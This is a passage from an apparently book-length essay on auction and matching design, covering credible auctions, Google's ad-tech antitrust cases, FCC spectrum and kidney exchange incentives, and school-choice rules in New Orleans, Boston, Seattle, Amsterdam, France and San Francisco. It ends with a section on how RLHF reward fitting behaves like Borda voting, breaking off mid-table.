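All three formats have a reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. The proof that only the ascending auction is both credible and strategyproof needs further technical conditions.

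A static auction cannot be both credible and strategy-proof. Suppose a winning bid of $100 could lead to a price of $60 or $99, depending on the other bids. Whenever the rules require $60, the seller can charge $99 without being caught. In a credible static auction, the winner's own bid must therefore determine what she pays. But then a bidder who wins with $100 could often have bid less, still won, and paid less, so bidding honestly is not always her best strategy.

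The ascending auction avoids the problem because the seller has to lie before he knows how high the last bidder will go. The price rises until only one bidder is left, and each bidder does best to stay in until it reaches her value. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, which makes the best reserve price $50, and Lena's last rival drops out at $60. The seller can accept $60, or invent another rival and push the price to $70. Lena's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $60 to $100, so she has a three in four chance of paying $70, and the lie earns him $52.50 on average, less than the $60 he could have accepted.

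If the seller had promised to sell without a reserve price, he could gain by lying. If Lena's rivals dropped out at $30, he could invent bids up to $50. She would pay that with a probability of five in seven, so he would expect about $35.70 on average instead of $30.

Akbarpour and Li also show that a seller finds it harder to cheat when bidders can tell each other what they saw, because she then needs one story that fits what everyone in the group saw. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) limits their credibility result. It proves that when only the seller knows what the item costs her, even the optimal first-price auction is not credible, though an ascending auction still can be.

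Organisations other than sellers can also run the rule. Akbarpour and Li mention school choice authorities and the American residency match, which publishes overall statistics but nothing that identifies individual doctors or hospitals. An applicant who ranks hospitals honestly must also trust the organisers to run the procedure they describe.

### Google's advertising auctions

Some internet advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds, so they can't use an ascending price. Under the trilemma, their operators have to choose between strategyproofness and credibility. Google's exchange has used both second-price and first-price auctions.

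When someone opens a web page, the publisher's ad server offers the ad space to exchanges, where software bids on behalf of advertisers. Google runs a leading ad server (DFP), an exchange (AdX) and a buying tool (Google Ads). It therefore acts for the seller and for many of the buyers, and runs the market where they trade.

Ad Tech Explained's *Google's Project Bernanke Explained* quotes a complaint by Texas and other states, which alleges that from 2010 until September 2019 Google encouraged its customers to believe that AdX ran second-price auctions. In 2019 Google moved to a first-price auction, so advertisers who had been bidding their full value had to guess how much less to bid. Google also introduced "unified pricing rules", which stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices for different buyers. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules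 instead* (2026) reports that Google presented these rules as a simplification.

The states' most serious claims concern adjustments that Google hid from bidders. They allege that under a programme called Project Bernanke, Google used data from publishers' ad servers to steer its own advertisers towards the price they needed to bid. Texas compares this to insider trading and says it let Google pay publishers less (Fox Business, *Google's secret 'Project Bernanke' revealed in Texas antitrust case*). Google acknowledged the project in a court filing and argued that the data was "comparable to data maintained by other buying tools" (quoted in TechYes, *Google secret project bernanke ad buying competitors texas*). The states also allege that Google varied its commission under a programme called Dynamic Revenue Share to help AdX win more auctions (AdExchanger, *The Industry Bristles From Latest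 Unredacted Revelations In Google Antitrust Suit*).

If these allegations are true, the second-price guarantee was misleading in the sense used here, because advertisers and publishers relied on a published rule while hidden adjustments changed the results. The American courts' findings are about monopoly and don't settle whether the guarantee was misleading.

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in eastern Virginia, found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers, where its share was 91 per cent, and for ad exchanges. She rejected the government's claim about a third market, for advertiser ad networks. She found that Google had unlawfully tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP, and had used a series of policies to disadvantage rivals (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). "First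 look" let AdX buy a space before other exchanges could bid. "Last look" let AdX bid after seeing the best rival bid. Index Exchange, a rival that is suing Google, compares this to opening the envelope with the winning bid before making one's own.

Last look harms rivals even if Google never invents a bid. Suppose the best outside bid for a space is $5 and an advertiser on AdX would pay up to $8. AdX can see the outside bid and win the space for $5.01, while the outside bidder had to bid without seeing any others. A first-price auction does not prevent this. Akbarpour and Li's theorem assumes a seller who cares only about revenue, so it does not cover an operator with a stake in one of the bidders.

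Google disputes the ruling on its publisher tools. According to AdExchanger's *Google Is Found Guilty Of Operating An Ad Tech Monopoly* (2025), Google vice president Lee-Anne Mulholland said that publishers have many options and choose Google because its tools are "simple, affordable and effective". She also pointed out that the court had not found that Google's advertiser tools or its acquisitions harmed competition.

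In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. Its published decision describes Dynamic Revenue Share as well as first look, last look and the unified pricing rules. Google has asked the EU's courts to annul the decision.

### What the courts ordered

In a separate American case about the advertisements beside Google's search results, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had used "pricing knobs" to raise what advertisers paid, according to PPC Land's *Google emphasizes AI competition after court rejects Chrome breakup demands*. In September 2025 he ordered Google to disclose material changes to its auctions, so that it could not raise prices by "secretly fine-tuning its ad auctions", as NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors* reports. He did not make Google give advertisers more data on individual searches. Advertisers will therefore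 learn when the rules change, but cannot check whether Google applied them to a particular auction.

Judge Brinkema announced her remedies on 2 September 2026. The Department of Justice had asked her to make Google sell AdX and open DFP's final auction code to the public. She refused both requests (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Her opinion called a sale "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). She reportedly reasoned that there was no obvious buyer, the market was changing quickly, appeals would delay any sale for years, and small publishers who use DFP for free might suffer.

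She ordered Google to share AdX's bids with rival ad servers in real time, to drop the unified pricing rules, and to stop using first look and last look for display advertisements on the open web. The order lasts six years, and a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee it. Google had proposed many of these measures, and said it was very pleased that the court had rejected a break-up. The Department of Justice (2026) called the relief substantial but did not rule out an appeal, as Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* notes.

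The remedy uses supervision to make the auction more credible. A monitor can compare records that no single bidder sees, so Google has fewer ways to cheat without being caught. Publishing the auction code would have let outsiders inspect the rule, but not the bids Google fed into it. Montoya doubts that rules of conduct will be enough, because the plaintiffs showed that Google repeatedly found new ways to favour itself after giving up old ones.

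### Owners of several television stations

The people who ran the American incentive auction of 2016–17 were not the problem. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought licences from television stations so that it could sell the airwaves to mobile phone companies. It used an auction with falling prices. In each round, a station's owner could accept a lower price for going off the air, or leave the auction and keep broadcasting. A computer checked whether the stations that stayed on the air would fit into the remaining channels. When there was no longer room for a station, its price stopped falling and the FCC bought its licence.

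The owner of a single station does best to stay in until the price falls below what the station is worth to him. Leaving earlier gives up a profitable sale, and staying longer risks selling at a loss. These choices are simple enough that the auction is obviously strategyproof in Shengwu Li's sense, but only for someone with one station to sell.

Suppose a city has four stations and the FCC needs to buy two, leaving room for the other two. For simplicity, it offers all four the same price.

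| Station | Value to its owner | If all owners are honest | If Beta's owner withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $10 million | Sells for $30 million | Sells for $60 million |
| Beta | $20 million | Sells for $30 million | Stays on the air |
| Gamma | $30 million | Stays on the air | Sells for $60 million |
| Delta | $60 million | Stays on the air | Stays on the air |

When everyone is honest, Delta leaves at $60 million and Gamma at $30 million. That fills the two channels, so the FCC buys Alpha and Beta for $30 million each. If Beta never enters, it takes one channel, and Delta fills the other when it leaves at $60 million. The FCC then pays $60 million each for Alpha and Gamma.

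A separate owner of Beta would lose a $10 million profit by withholding it. But a firm that owns both Alpha and Beta would raise its profit from $30 million to $50 million by withholding Beta. The FCC would then pay twice as much, and the city would lose a station that its owner values at $30 million instead of one valued at $20 million.

Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025) document in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* that many firms held several licences. They estimate each station's value, simulate the auction with and without strategic withholding, and find that withholding raised payments to stations by between 13.5 and 42.4 per cent.

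These figures depend on the researchers' estimates of owners' true values, which are private, and on how much withholding the model allows. The estimate roughly doubled from an earlier version, in which Doraszelski and colleagues gave a range of 7.0 to 20.7 per cent and described it as conservative. A simulation can show that firms had a strong incentive to withhold stations, but it is weaker evidence about what any particular firm did.

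Higher payments are also not a pure loss to society, since most of the extra money moves from the government to station owners. The loss comes from closing the wrong stations, as with Gamma in the example. The researchers still judge the auction valuable overall, and in Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction* they recommend that future designs account for joint ownership. Their estimate does not show that officials believed the guarantee covered these firms, so it does not support a verdict that the guarantee was misleading.

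### Hospitals that keep their easiest pairs

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to give one but has the wrong blood or tissue type. Kidney exchange solves this by swapping donors between such pairs. Its early designers adapted top trading cycles and asked whether a patient could gain by misreporting which kidneys were acceptable. But patients seldom deal with an exchange themselves. Their hospital decides whether to submit a pair to a national platform or arrange a swap among its own patients.

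Suppose four patient-donor pairs form a line in which each can swap only with its neighbours. Riverside Hospital treats the two patients in the middle, and two other hospitals treat one each at the ends. If Riverside submits its pairs, the platform can match the first with the second and the third with the fourth, and all four patients get kidneys. If Riverside instead swaps its own two pairs with each other, its patients still get kidneys but the other two don't. Riverside therefore gains no transplants by submitting its pairs.

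Sometimes a hospital's own patients do better if it withholds pairs. Suppose there are seven pairs in a line.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Hilltop | Riverside | Riverside | Riverside | Hilltop | Hilltop | Riverside |

1. If both hospitals submit everyone, the platform can arrange at most three swaps, so at least one patient misses out.
2. If that patient is Riverside's, Riverside can withhold pairs 2 and 3 and swap them itself. The platform then does best to match 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, and all four of Riverside's patients get kidneys.
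3. If that patient is Hilltop's, Hilltop can withhold pairs 5 and 6 and swap them. The platform then does best to match 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and all three of Hilltop's patients get kidneys.

Therefore, no platform can always arrange as many swaps as possible and also guarantee that hospitals never gain by withholding pairs. Using a lottery to choose which patient misses out does not help, because at least one hospital could still avoid the risk by withholding pairs.

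Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, found that American hospitals arranged most exchange transplants themselves rather than through the national platforms, and that individual hospitals were too small to find matches efficiently. They estimate that correcting the market's failures could increase exchange transplants by 30 to 63 per cent. NBER's summary of the research, also titled *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, puts the total at about 800 exchange patients a year, so the increase would be roughly 240 to 500 patients.

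A hospital that arranges a swap internally may be trying to gain an advantage, or it may want to avoid the cost and trouble of dealing with a platform. Agarwal and colleagues' model includes both explanations. Hospitals weigh only part of the benefit to their patients against their own costs, and platforms reward them poorly for submitting useful pairs. The figure of 30 to 63 per cent comes from a model fitted to data, and no one has tested it by making every hospital take part.

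A points system is meant to correct the rewards. A hospital earns points when it submits pairs that help a platform arrange more transplants, and spends them when its own patients receive kidneys. In the four-pair example, Riverside would earn points for the two transplants its pairs made possible elsewhere, and could use them later for a patient who is hard to match. As with the food banks' shares, this works because hospitals keep returning with more patients. The *Online Appendix* (2019) to Agarwal and colleagues' article estimates the welfare gain from setting these rewards optimally.

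Points do not reduce the costs that discourage hospitals from using a platform. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that removing the inefficiency would require either making participation mandatory by law or combining better reward systems with changes in how hospitals are reimbursed.

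## Whether families and officials can understand the rule

Hospitals understood kidney exchange well enough to keep their easiest-to-match pairs for themselves. Families and school officials often understand much less about the rule that assigns school places, and several school systems have chosen or abandoned a rule partly because of how easy or hard it was to explain. Officials need an explanation as much as families do, because they have to answer to parents whose child missed out on a place.

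### Top trading cycles in New Orleans

Top trading cycles is Pareto efficient and strategyproof, but *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues, 2017) identifies only one school system that had used it. That system was the Recovery School District, a state body that oversaw most schools in New Orleans. In 2012 it brought its 73 schools under a single application called OneApp. Its officials weighed efficiency against justified envy and chose top trading cycles because they wanted "as many students as possible" to get their top choice. They expected the rule to be hard to explain, so they taught staff how it worked and published an overview. A year later they replaced it with deferred acceptance.

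Abdulkadiroğlu and his co-authors reran applications from New Orleans and Boston under both rules, using the main entry grades.

| | New Orleans, top trading cycles | New Orleans, deferred acceptance | Boston, top trading cycles | Boston, deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got first choice | 64.5% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Got no place | 18.6% | 18.1% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Had justified envy | 13.2% | 0% | 6.8% | 0% |

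Trading priorities raised the share of children who got their first choice by less than one percentage point. Trading helps when two children each have high priority at the school the other wants. This is probably uncommon where priority comes from living nearby or having a sibling at the school, since many of these families want that school anyway. The two rules differ more in New York, which has more than 80,000 applicants a year and over 750 programmes, so these figures may not apply to every city.

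New Orleans officials gave three reasons for the switch.

1. They wanted more schools to join OneApp, including some that audition applicants for music and the arts. A school like that has its own preferences and might try to enrol a student outside the system, as British consultants did.
2. Staff could not explain to a family why another child had got a place and theirs had not.
3. OneApp was about to handle state vouchers for private schools. Louisiana's education department thought that families with justified envy might be able to sue under the law that expanded the vouchers, known as Act 2.

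In the example of Ann, Ben and Cara, staff would have to tell Cara that she didn't get a place at North because Ben traded his priority at South for Ann's at North. Cara could reasonably ask what Ben's claim to South has to do with North. Under deferred acceptance, staff can tell any family turned down by a school that every child the school admitted had higher priority than theirs.

Boston's task force recommended top trading cycles because deferred acceptance "cuts down on the amount of choice afforded to families", but officials overruled it, partly to protect sibling priorities. New Orleans had legal and practical problems that Boston did not mention. The only reason both cities gave for rejecting top trading cycles was that it was hard to explain.

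Supporters of top trading cycles also lacked a good account of what priorities do under it until Abdulkadiroğlu and his co-authors proved that, when each school has one seat, no other efficient and strategyproof rule has less justified envy. They define one rule as having less justified envy than another if, for every input, its cases are a subset of the other's. The theorem does not extend to schools with many seats, but the data also favour top trading cycles. A serial dictatorship, which ignores priorities, would have left 17.8 per cent of applicants in New Orleans and 14.8 per cent in Boston with justified envy.

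Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that some district might have chosen top trading cycles if it had known this result. The result would probably not have persuaded New Orleans to keep the rule, because staff there would still have had to explain themselves to about one family in eight. Three of the five researchers advise the institute that helped design OneApp, so their account of the officials' reasons comes from people close to the decision.

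Education Next's *The New Orleans OneApp* reports that some residents misunderstood or distrusted the system even after the rule changed.

### How Boston's neighbourhood priority disappeared

Deferred acceptance is easier to explain, but Boston used it for years without noticing that a detail had cancelled one of the city's main policies. When Boston stopped using race in school assignment in 1999, it also reduced the priority for children living in the walk zone around a school from every seat to half the seats. The other half were open seats, where living nearby gave no advantage. Newspapers presented the 50–50 split as a compromise between people who wanted neighbourhood schools and people who wanted choice. The city kept the split when it adopted deferred acceptance in 2005.

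A child from the walk zone qualifies for both kinds of seat, so the computer has to fill one kind first. Boston filled the walk-zone seats first. Suppose a school has two seats of each kind, and a lottery puts its eight applicants in the order shown.

| Place in lottery | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Near | Far | Near | Far | Near | Far | Near | Far |
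| No walk-zone priority | Seat | Seat | Seat | Seat | – | – | – | – |
| Walk-zone seats first | Walk-zone | Open | Walk-zone | Open | – | – | – | – |
| Open seats first | Open | Open | Walk-zone | – | Walk-zone | – | – | – |

If the school fills the walk-zone seats first, it admits the same children it would with no neighbourhood priority. Children 1 and 3 had good enough lottery places to win open seats, but they take the walk-zone seats instead. Children 5 and 7, who have poor lottery places, must then compete for the open seats. If the school fills the open seats first, child 1 takes one of them, children 3 and 5 take the walk-zone seats, and neighbours get three of the four seats. India's recruiters also fill open posts first.

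*Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) found the same effect in Boston's records for 2009 to 2012. Among 8,333 applicants to one kindergarten grade, the city's system placed 47.2 per cent in a walk-zone school. The figure would have been 46.2 per cent with no walk-zone priority and 57.4 per cent with priority at every seat. Filling open seats first would have raised the city's figure to 54.8 per cent without changing the 50–50 split. Boston's system had about the same effect as reserving 5 to 10 per cent of seats and filling them last.

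The poor lottery places of the remaining neighbours explain only part of this. A separate lottery for the open seats would have raised the share to just 48.4 per cent, because few neighbours are left to compete after many have taken walk-zone seats.

Dur and his co-authors prove that filling a school's open seats earlier never reduces the number of neighbours it admits. The effect across a city is less certain, because each child who loses a place may displace another elsewhere. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with four schools and eight children. Turning one open seat into a walk-zone seat cuts the number of children at their walk-zone schools from six to five.

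Mayor Thomas Menino reopened the debate in January 2012 by calling for a system that put children in schools closer to home. More than 70 public meetings followed. Some supporters of neighbourhood schools were convinced that the priority was not working but could not find out why. The cause also surprised the researchers, two of whom had advised Boston on its 2005 reform.

Both sides used the discovery once it was explained. Supporters of neighbourhood schools argued that the error had kept hundreds of children out of schools near their homes. Some supporters of choice fought to keep both the 50–50 split and the order of filling seats, because the split looked like a concession on their part.

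City staff at first recommended an order between the two extremes, partly because two lottery numbers per child would be hard to describe. Superintendent Carol Johnson then proposed ending walk-zone priority because people believed in an advantage that did not exist. The School Committee voted six to one for her proposal in March 2013, as part of a plan that offered each family six to nine schools based on its address (Oliveira and Ruch, 2013).

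Deferred acceptance had respected the priorities at every seat, as its theorem guarantees. People drew their false conclusion from the figure of 50 per cent, not from this guarantee. The theorem holds for any order of filling the seats, and nobody had chosen that order as a matter of policy.

### Seattle's unexplained amendment

In 1999 Seattle adopted deferred acceptance, which made it unnecessary for families to game their school rankings. Parents knew it as the Barnhart–Waldman amendment, a change made by former school board members. In November 2009, *Enrollment Questions (Some Thoughts from the Boundaries Work Session)*, a post on a Seattle parents' blog, explained the amendment as letting families rank schools differently depending on whether they got their first choice. The post predicted that filling in the form would be "quite the game" for as long as the amendment remained. One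 reader asked people who used the amendment's name to add that it was the Gale–Shapley algorithm, so that others could look it up.

By then the board had approved a new plan that guaranteed children entering kindergarten, sixth grade and ninth grade a place at their neighbourhood school. The superintendent said families had asked for a plan that was "easy for them to understand", according to Westside Seattle's *School Board approves student assignment plan*. Seattle also returned to the Boston mechanism for families who wanted a different school, although staff said the old algorithm would stay in the software during the transition.

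The plan's main attraction was probably the guaranteed place, which a pure choice system could not offer. One blog cannot show how most families felt, but the post shows that even parents who followed board meetings closely thought the strategyproof rule rewarded strategy. Few people were likely to defend the rule by arguing that it let families state their true preferences safely.

### One lottery number or several in Amsterdam

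When Amsterdam's secondary schools adopted deferred acceptance in 2015, they had to explain why two pupils who wanted each other's places could not swap. Each school held its own lottery among applicants with equal priority. Separate lotteries like these could easily produce the rankings in the example of Ann, Ben and Cara, where Ann and Ben each end up preferring the other's school. A group of parents sued for the right to swap and lost.

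A swap would benefit both families and take no place from anyone else, but it would put Ben at North ahead of Cara, who did better in North's lottery. It would also weaken strategyproofness, because if pupils could trade places afterwards, one might gain by listing a popular school she did not want and exchanging it for the school she did.

The following year Amsterdam gave each pupil a single lottery number that applied at every school. If all the schools rank pupils in the same order, deferred acceptance becomes a serial dictatorship, and no two pupils can both gain by swapping. If the order is Cara, Ann, Ben, Cara gets North, Ann gets South and Ben gets West. Ben would like to move, but neither Cara nor Ann wants to swap with him.

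A pupil who draws a bad single lottery number is at a disadvantage at every school, whereas separate lotteries give the pupil another chance at each one. The economist Monique de Haan and her colleagues compared the two methods using Amsterdam pupils' preferences. A single number gave more pupils their first choice, but separate lotteries gave more pupils one of their top two or three. A city has to choose between these results, and the single number has the practical advantage that officials never have to refuse a swap that would help both pupils.

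Extra lotteries had another small drawback in Boston's data. When Dur and colleagues gave each child one number for walk-zone seats and another for open seats, 2,082 kindergarten applicants got no place, compared with 2,055 when each child had a single number.

### France gives up ranked lists

Anger about lotteries led France to make a much larger change. Until 2017, applicants to higher education ranked their choices on a national website called APB, which used a procedure related to deferred acceptance. Ordinary university courses could not select students by their grades. If a course had too many applicants, APB chose among them by where they lived and how high they had ranked the course, and then by lottery. The lotteries caused an outcry in 2017, and the data protection authority told the government to stop leaving such decisions entirely to an algorithm.

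Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018 and ended the lotteries by having universities rank their applicants. Applicants no longer rank the courses they apply to. They receive offers over a period of weeks and can hold one while they wait for others.

France could have replaced the lottery with the universities' own rankings and still asked applicants to rank their choices. Because it dropped the ranked lists, a computer can no longer work through every rejection at once, and applicants carry out those steps themselves. Each time someone accepts a better offer, she frees a place for the next person on a waiting list. If everyone always kept their best offer and answered immediately, the process would end in the stable assignment that applicants like least, because the universities make the offers.

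In practice, applicants take time to answer offers. When the first offers went out in May 2018, about half of the applicants had none. American hospitals had faced similar delays in the 1940s. Supporters of Parcoursup can reply that applicants make better decisions once they know which courses will take them, and that no one has to worry about ranking courses in the wrong order. That worry is smaller under a strategyproof rule, so avoiding it matters less. Parcoursup has since partly returned to ranking, and asks applicants who are still waiting in the summer to rank their remaining choices.

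The new system was not clearly easier to understand either. A lottery is simple to describe, whereas each Parcoursup course ranks applicants by its own criteria. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council ruled that, once admissions were over, universities must publish the criteria they had used.

### San Francisco's "lottery"

Parents in San Francisco call their school assignment system "the lottery", although it draws lots only to break ties between children with equal priority. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, interviewed 13 parents, analysed 128 online posts and examined 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm. One said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." Another had heard from some parents that she should list as many schools as possible, and from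 others that listing only two would improve her chances at both.

The second piece of advice is wrong under any strategyproof rule, but parents could not be sure that San Francisco used one. Robertson and colleagues describe its algorithm as a variant of top trading cycles, which the school board approved in March 2010. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that staff apparently never put that decision into effect, and that the district had declined to publish its algorithm. The parents' distrust was partly reasonable, since they had to take the district's word for which rule was in use.

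The interviews cannot show how common this confusion was, because Robertson and her co-authors recruited parents through online groups, and all 12 households that answered a background survey included someone with a degree. The applications cover many more families. Children from areas with the lowest test scores had priority at most schools, and 96 per cent of them got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of other children. Children with priority listed 5.5 schools on average, while the others listed 11.6. The researchers suggest that better-off families may have listed more schools as a strategy. This is weak evidence, because a family without priority that ranks schools honestly also has good reason to list more of them.

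The children with priority still enrolled in lower-scoring schools, where an average of 45.0 per cent of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2 per cent at other children's schools. Some families could not use their priority because they had no way to reach a distant school. One mother without a car described having to take a kindergartner with special needs three blocks uphill in the rain. A rule can perfectly satisfy the preferences parents write on a form even when transport has determined what they write.

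In December 2018 the school board found that segregation had increased under the system and voted to replace it. According to the district, SFUSD, the board wanted more predictability and transparency as well as integrated schools. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) postponed the zone-based replacement, which was due to start in 2026–27.

Mission Local's *Meet the S.F. school board candidates* (2026) describes parents who still spend hours researching schools, and some who give false addresses in low-scoring areas to gain priority. Strategyproofness does not prevent false addresses, because the theorem covers only the ranked list and assumes that addresses are correct. In October 2026 the board voted to move towards neighbourhood schools. SFUSD (2026) told families that a child's school "should not come down to luck". The board's final vote is due in April 2027, and the new system would begin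 with 2028–29 enrolment.

### When the simpler rule is worse

Officials who value rules that are easy to explain may end up with a worse one. The Boston mechanism is simple to describe, but it rewards families for gaming it, so Boston abandoned it in 2005. Sending every child to the nearest school is even simpler. Che and colleagues show the drawback with a model of two districts that have one school each. A family that wants to live in one district and use the other's school has to give up either the home or the school it prefers, whereas school choice can let it have both.

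This objection is weak in New Orleans, where the rule that was easier to explain reduced the share of first-choice assignments by less than one percentage point and removed all justified envy. It is much stronger in Seattle, which returned to a rule under which families can do worse by ranking schools honestly. San Francisco is harder to judge. Robertson and her co-authors note that many schools there had become more segregated than their neighbourhoods, so neighbourhood assignment might not make segregation worse. But it could take away the priority that lets children from low-scoring areas attend schools elsewhere.

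Whether people can understand the rule also depends on what they need to know about it. The experiment with Colchester parents suggests that explaining the procedure more fully would not be enough to make families honest. Families mainly need to know that honesty is safe and why their child missed a place.

Officials need to know how the rule affects their policies. Boston's staff could describe walk-zone and open seats correctly without knowing that the distinction made almost no difference. They could have rerun one year's applications without the walk-zone priority and seen that only about 3 per cent of the kindergarten results changed. A district can run this kind of test even on a rule that few people understand, and publish the results for families. Complexity alone is therefore a weaker reason to reject a rule when officials are willing to do both.

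## Which axioms AI preference training satisfies and breaks

Boston's officials did not know that the order in which a computer filled school seats had cancelled their neighbourhood priority. AI developers can also make a policy choice unknowingly when they train a chatbot on the judgments of people who disagree. They must combine those judgments into one score for each answer, and any procedure for doing so is an aggregation rule with its own properties.

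### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train on human judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps.

1. Annotators, the people who give the feedback, see a prompt and two answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a numerical score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices.
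3. Developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Step 2 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. In this model, the chance that an annotator prefers answer y to answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r(y) is the score of answer y and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent.

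Developers look for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. This is the same as minimising a total penalty, called the loss, which adds log(1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))) for every comparison in which an annotator chose y over z. Each term is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher, and it keeps growing as the rejected answer's score rises further above the chosen answer's.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one set of scores underlies everyone's choices, so it treats disagreement as random error. That is reasonable when annotators are checking arithmetic. But annotators who disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be have different preferences, and a single set of scores has to favour some of them over others.

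### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The fitted scores favour the same answers as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each annotator gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it. Dividing an answer's points by the largest possible total gives its average win rate.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. P(y, z) is the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer z.

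1. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any one score cannot reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero.
2. That slope is proportional to the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), taken over answers z drawn in the same way as the answers that annotators compare.
3. The average of P(y, z) therefore equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)). In other words, y's actual win rate equals the win rate that the scores predict for it.
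4. The predicted win rate rises with r(y), and it depends on r(y) in the same way for every answer. The answer with the higher Borda score must therefore have the higher reward.

The equation in step 3 goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. It means that under these ideal conditions RLHF has the properties of the Borda count. RLHF then never reverses a unanimous preference, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also does at least as well against every third answer. It also tends to favour compromise answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority likes best and everyone else dislikes. Critics of the Borda count say this rewards blandness.

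Some developers collect several judgments on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's verdict, treating the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats by a majority.

### Near-duplicate answers

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins under any sensible rule. Now add B′, a slightly worse paraphrase of B.

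| Answer | Points from each of 55 annotators (A, B, B′) | Points from each of 45 annotators (B, B′, A) | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 145 |
| B′ | 0 | 1 | 45 |

B now has the highest score, although 55 annotators still prefer A to it. B has collected 100 points for beating its own paraphrase.

If annotators had split evenly between B and B′, each would have had 95 points and A would have stayed ahead. But even paraphrases that nobody can tell apart can change the result when there is a third answer. Suppose 55 annotators prefer A to B, 60 prefer A to C, and 68 prefer B to C. A leads B by 115 points to 113. If we add C′, a perfect paraphrase of C, A gains another 60 points and B another 68, so B wins by 181 to 175, even though C′ adds no information about A or B.

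Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. Clones are likely in RLHF because developers usually get the answers from a language model, which may phrase one answer in dozens of ways and another in only two or three. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of an answer barely changes any answer's reward. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting is not robust in this sense.

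The proposed repair weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Suppose the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain answers at three of its corners.

| Answer's position | Weight before | Weight after adding a near-copy |
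|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The copy takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles, and the other two answers lose little. In the example, C and C′ would share roughly the weight that C had alone, so A would stay ahead.

The repair depends on how developers measure distance between answers. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" should count as far apart, but a poor measure could treat them as clones. The proof also assumes that annotators value close answers almost equally, so that they split nearly evenly between them. The example with B and B′ breaks this assumption because all 100 annotators preferred B. If A had half the weight and B and B′ a quarter each, B would still overtake A, with a weighted win rate of 60 per cent to A's 52.5 per cent. These rates count an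 answer against itself as a tie.

A further assumption is that annotators compare every pair of answers often enough to reveal the true proportions. But developers often generate new answers for each comparison, so many appear only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first.

They also tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Romance had the highest average reward under standard fitting, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. The rewards hardly changed under the weighted method. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they say it does not measure how often clones distort real training.

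### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

A real reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it can't rely on a separate stored score for each answer. Instead, it calculates scores from features, which are numbers that describe an answer. In the simplest version, developers take the features from an existing language model and fit a weight for each one. An answer's score is the weighted sum of its features, so the reward model is linear.

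*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward model fitted in the standard way can reverse a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why with a small case, which the next table adapts with invented features. Every annotator values an answer at its warmth plus half its detail. The developers must choose two weights whose squares add up to 1. The best fit is a weight of about 1.00 on detail and 0.06 on warmth.

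| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to every annotator | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
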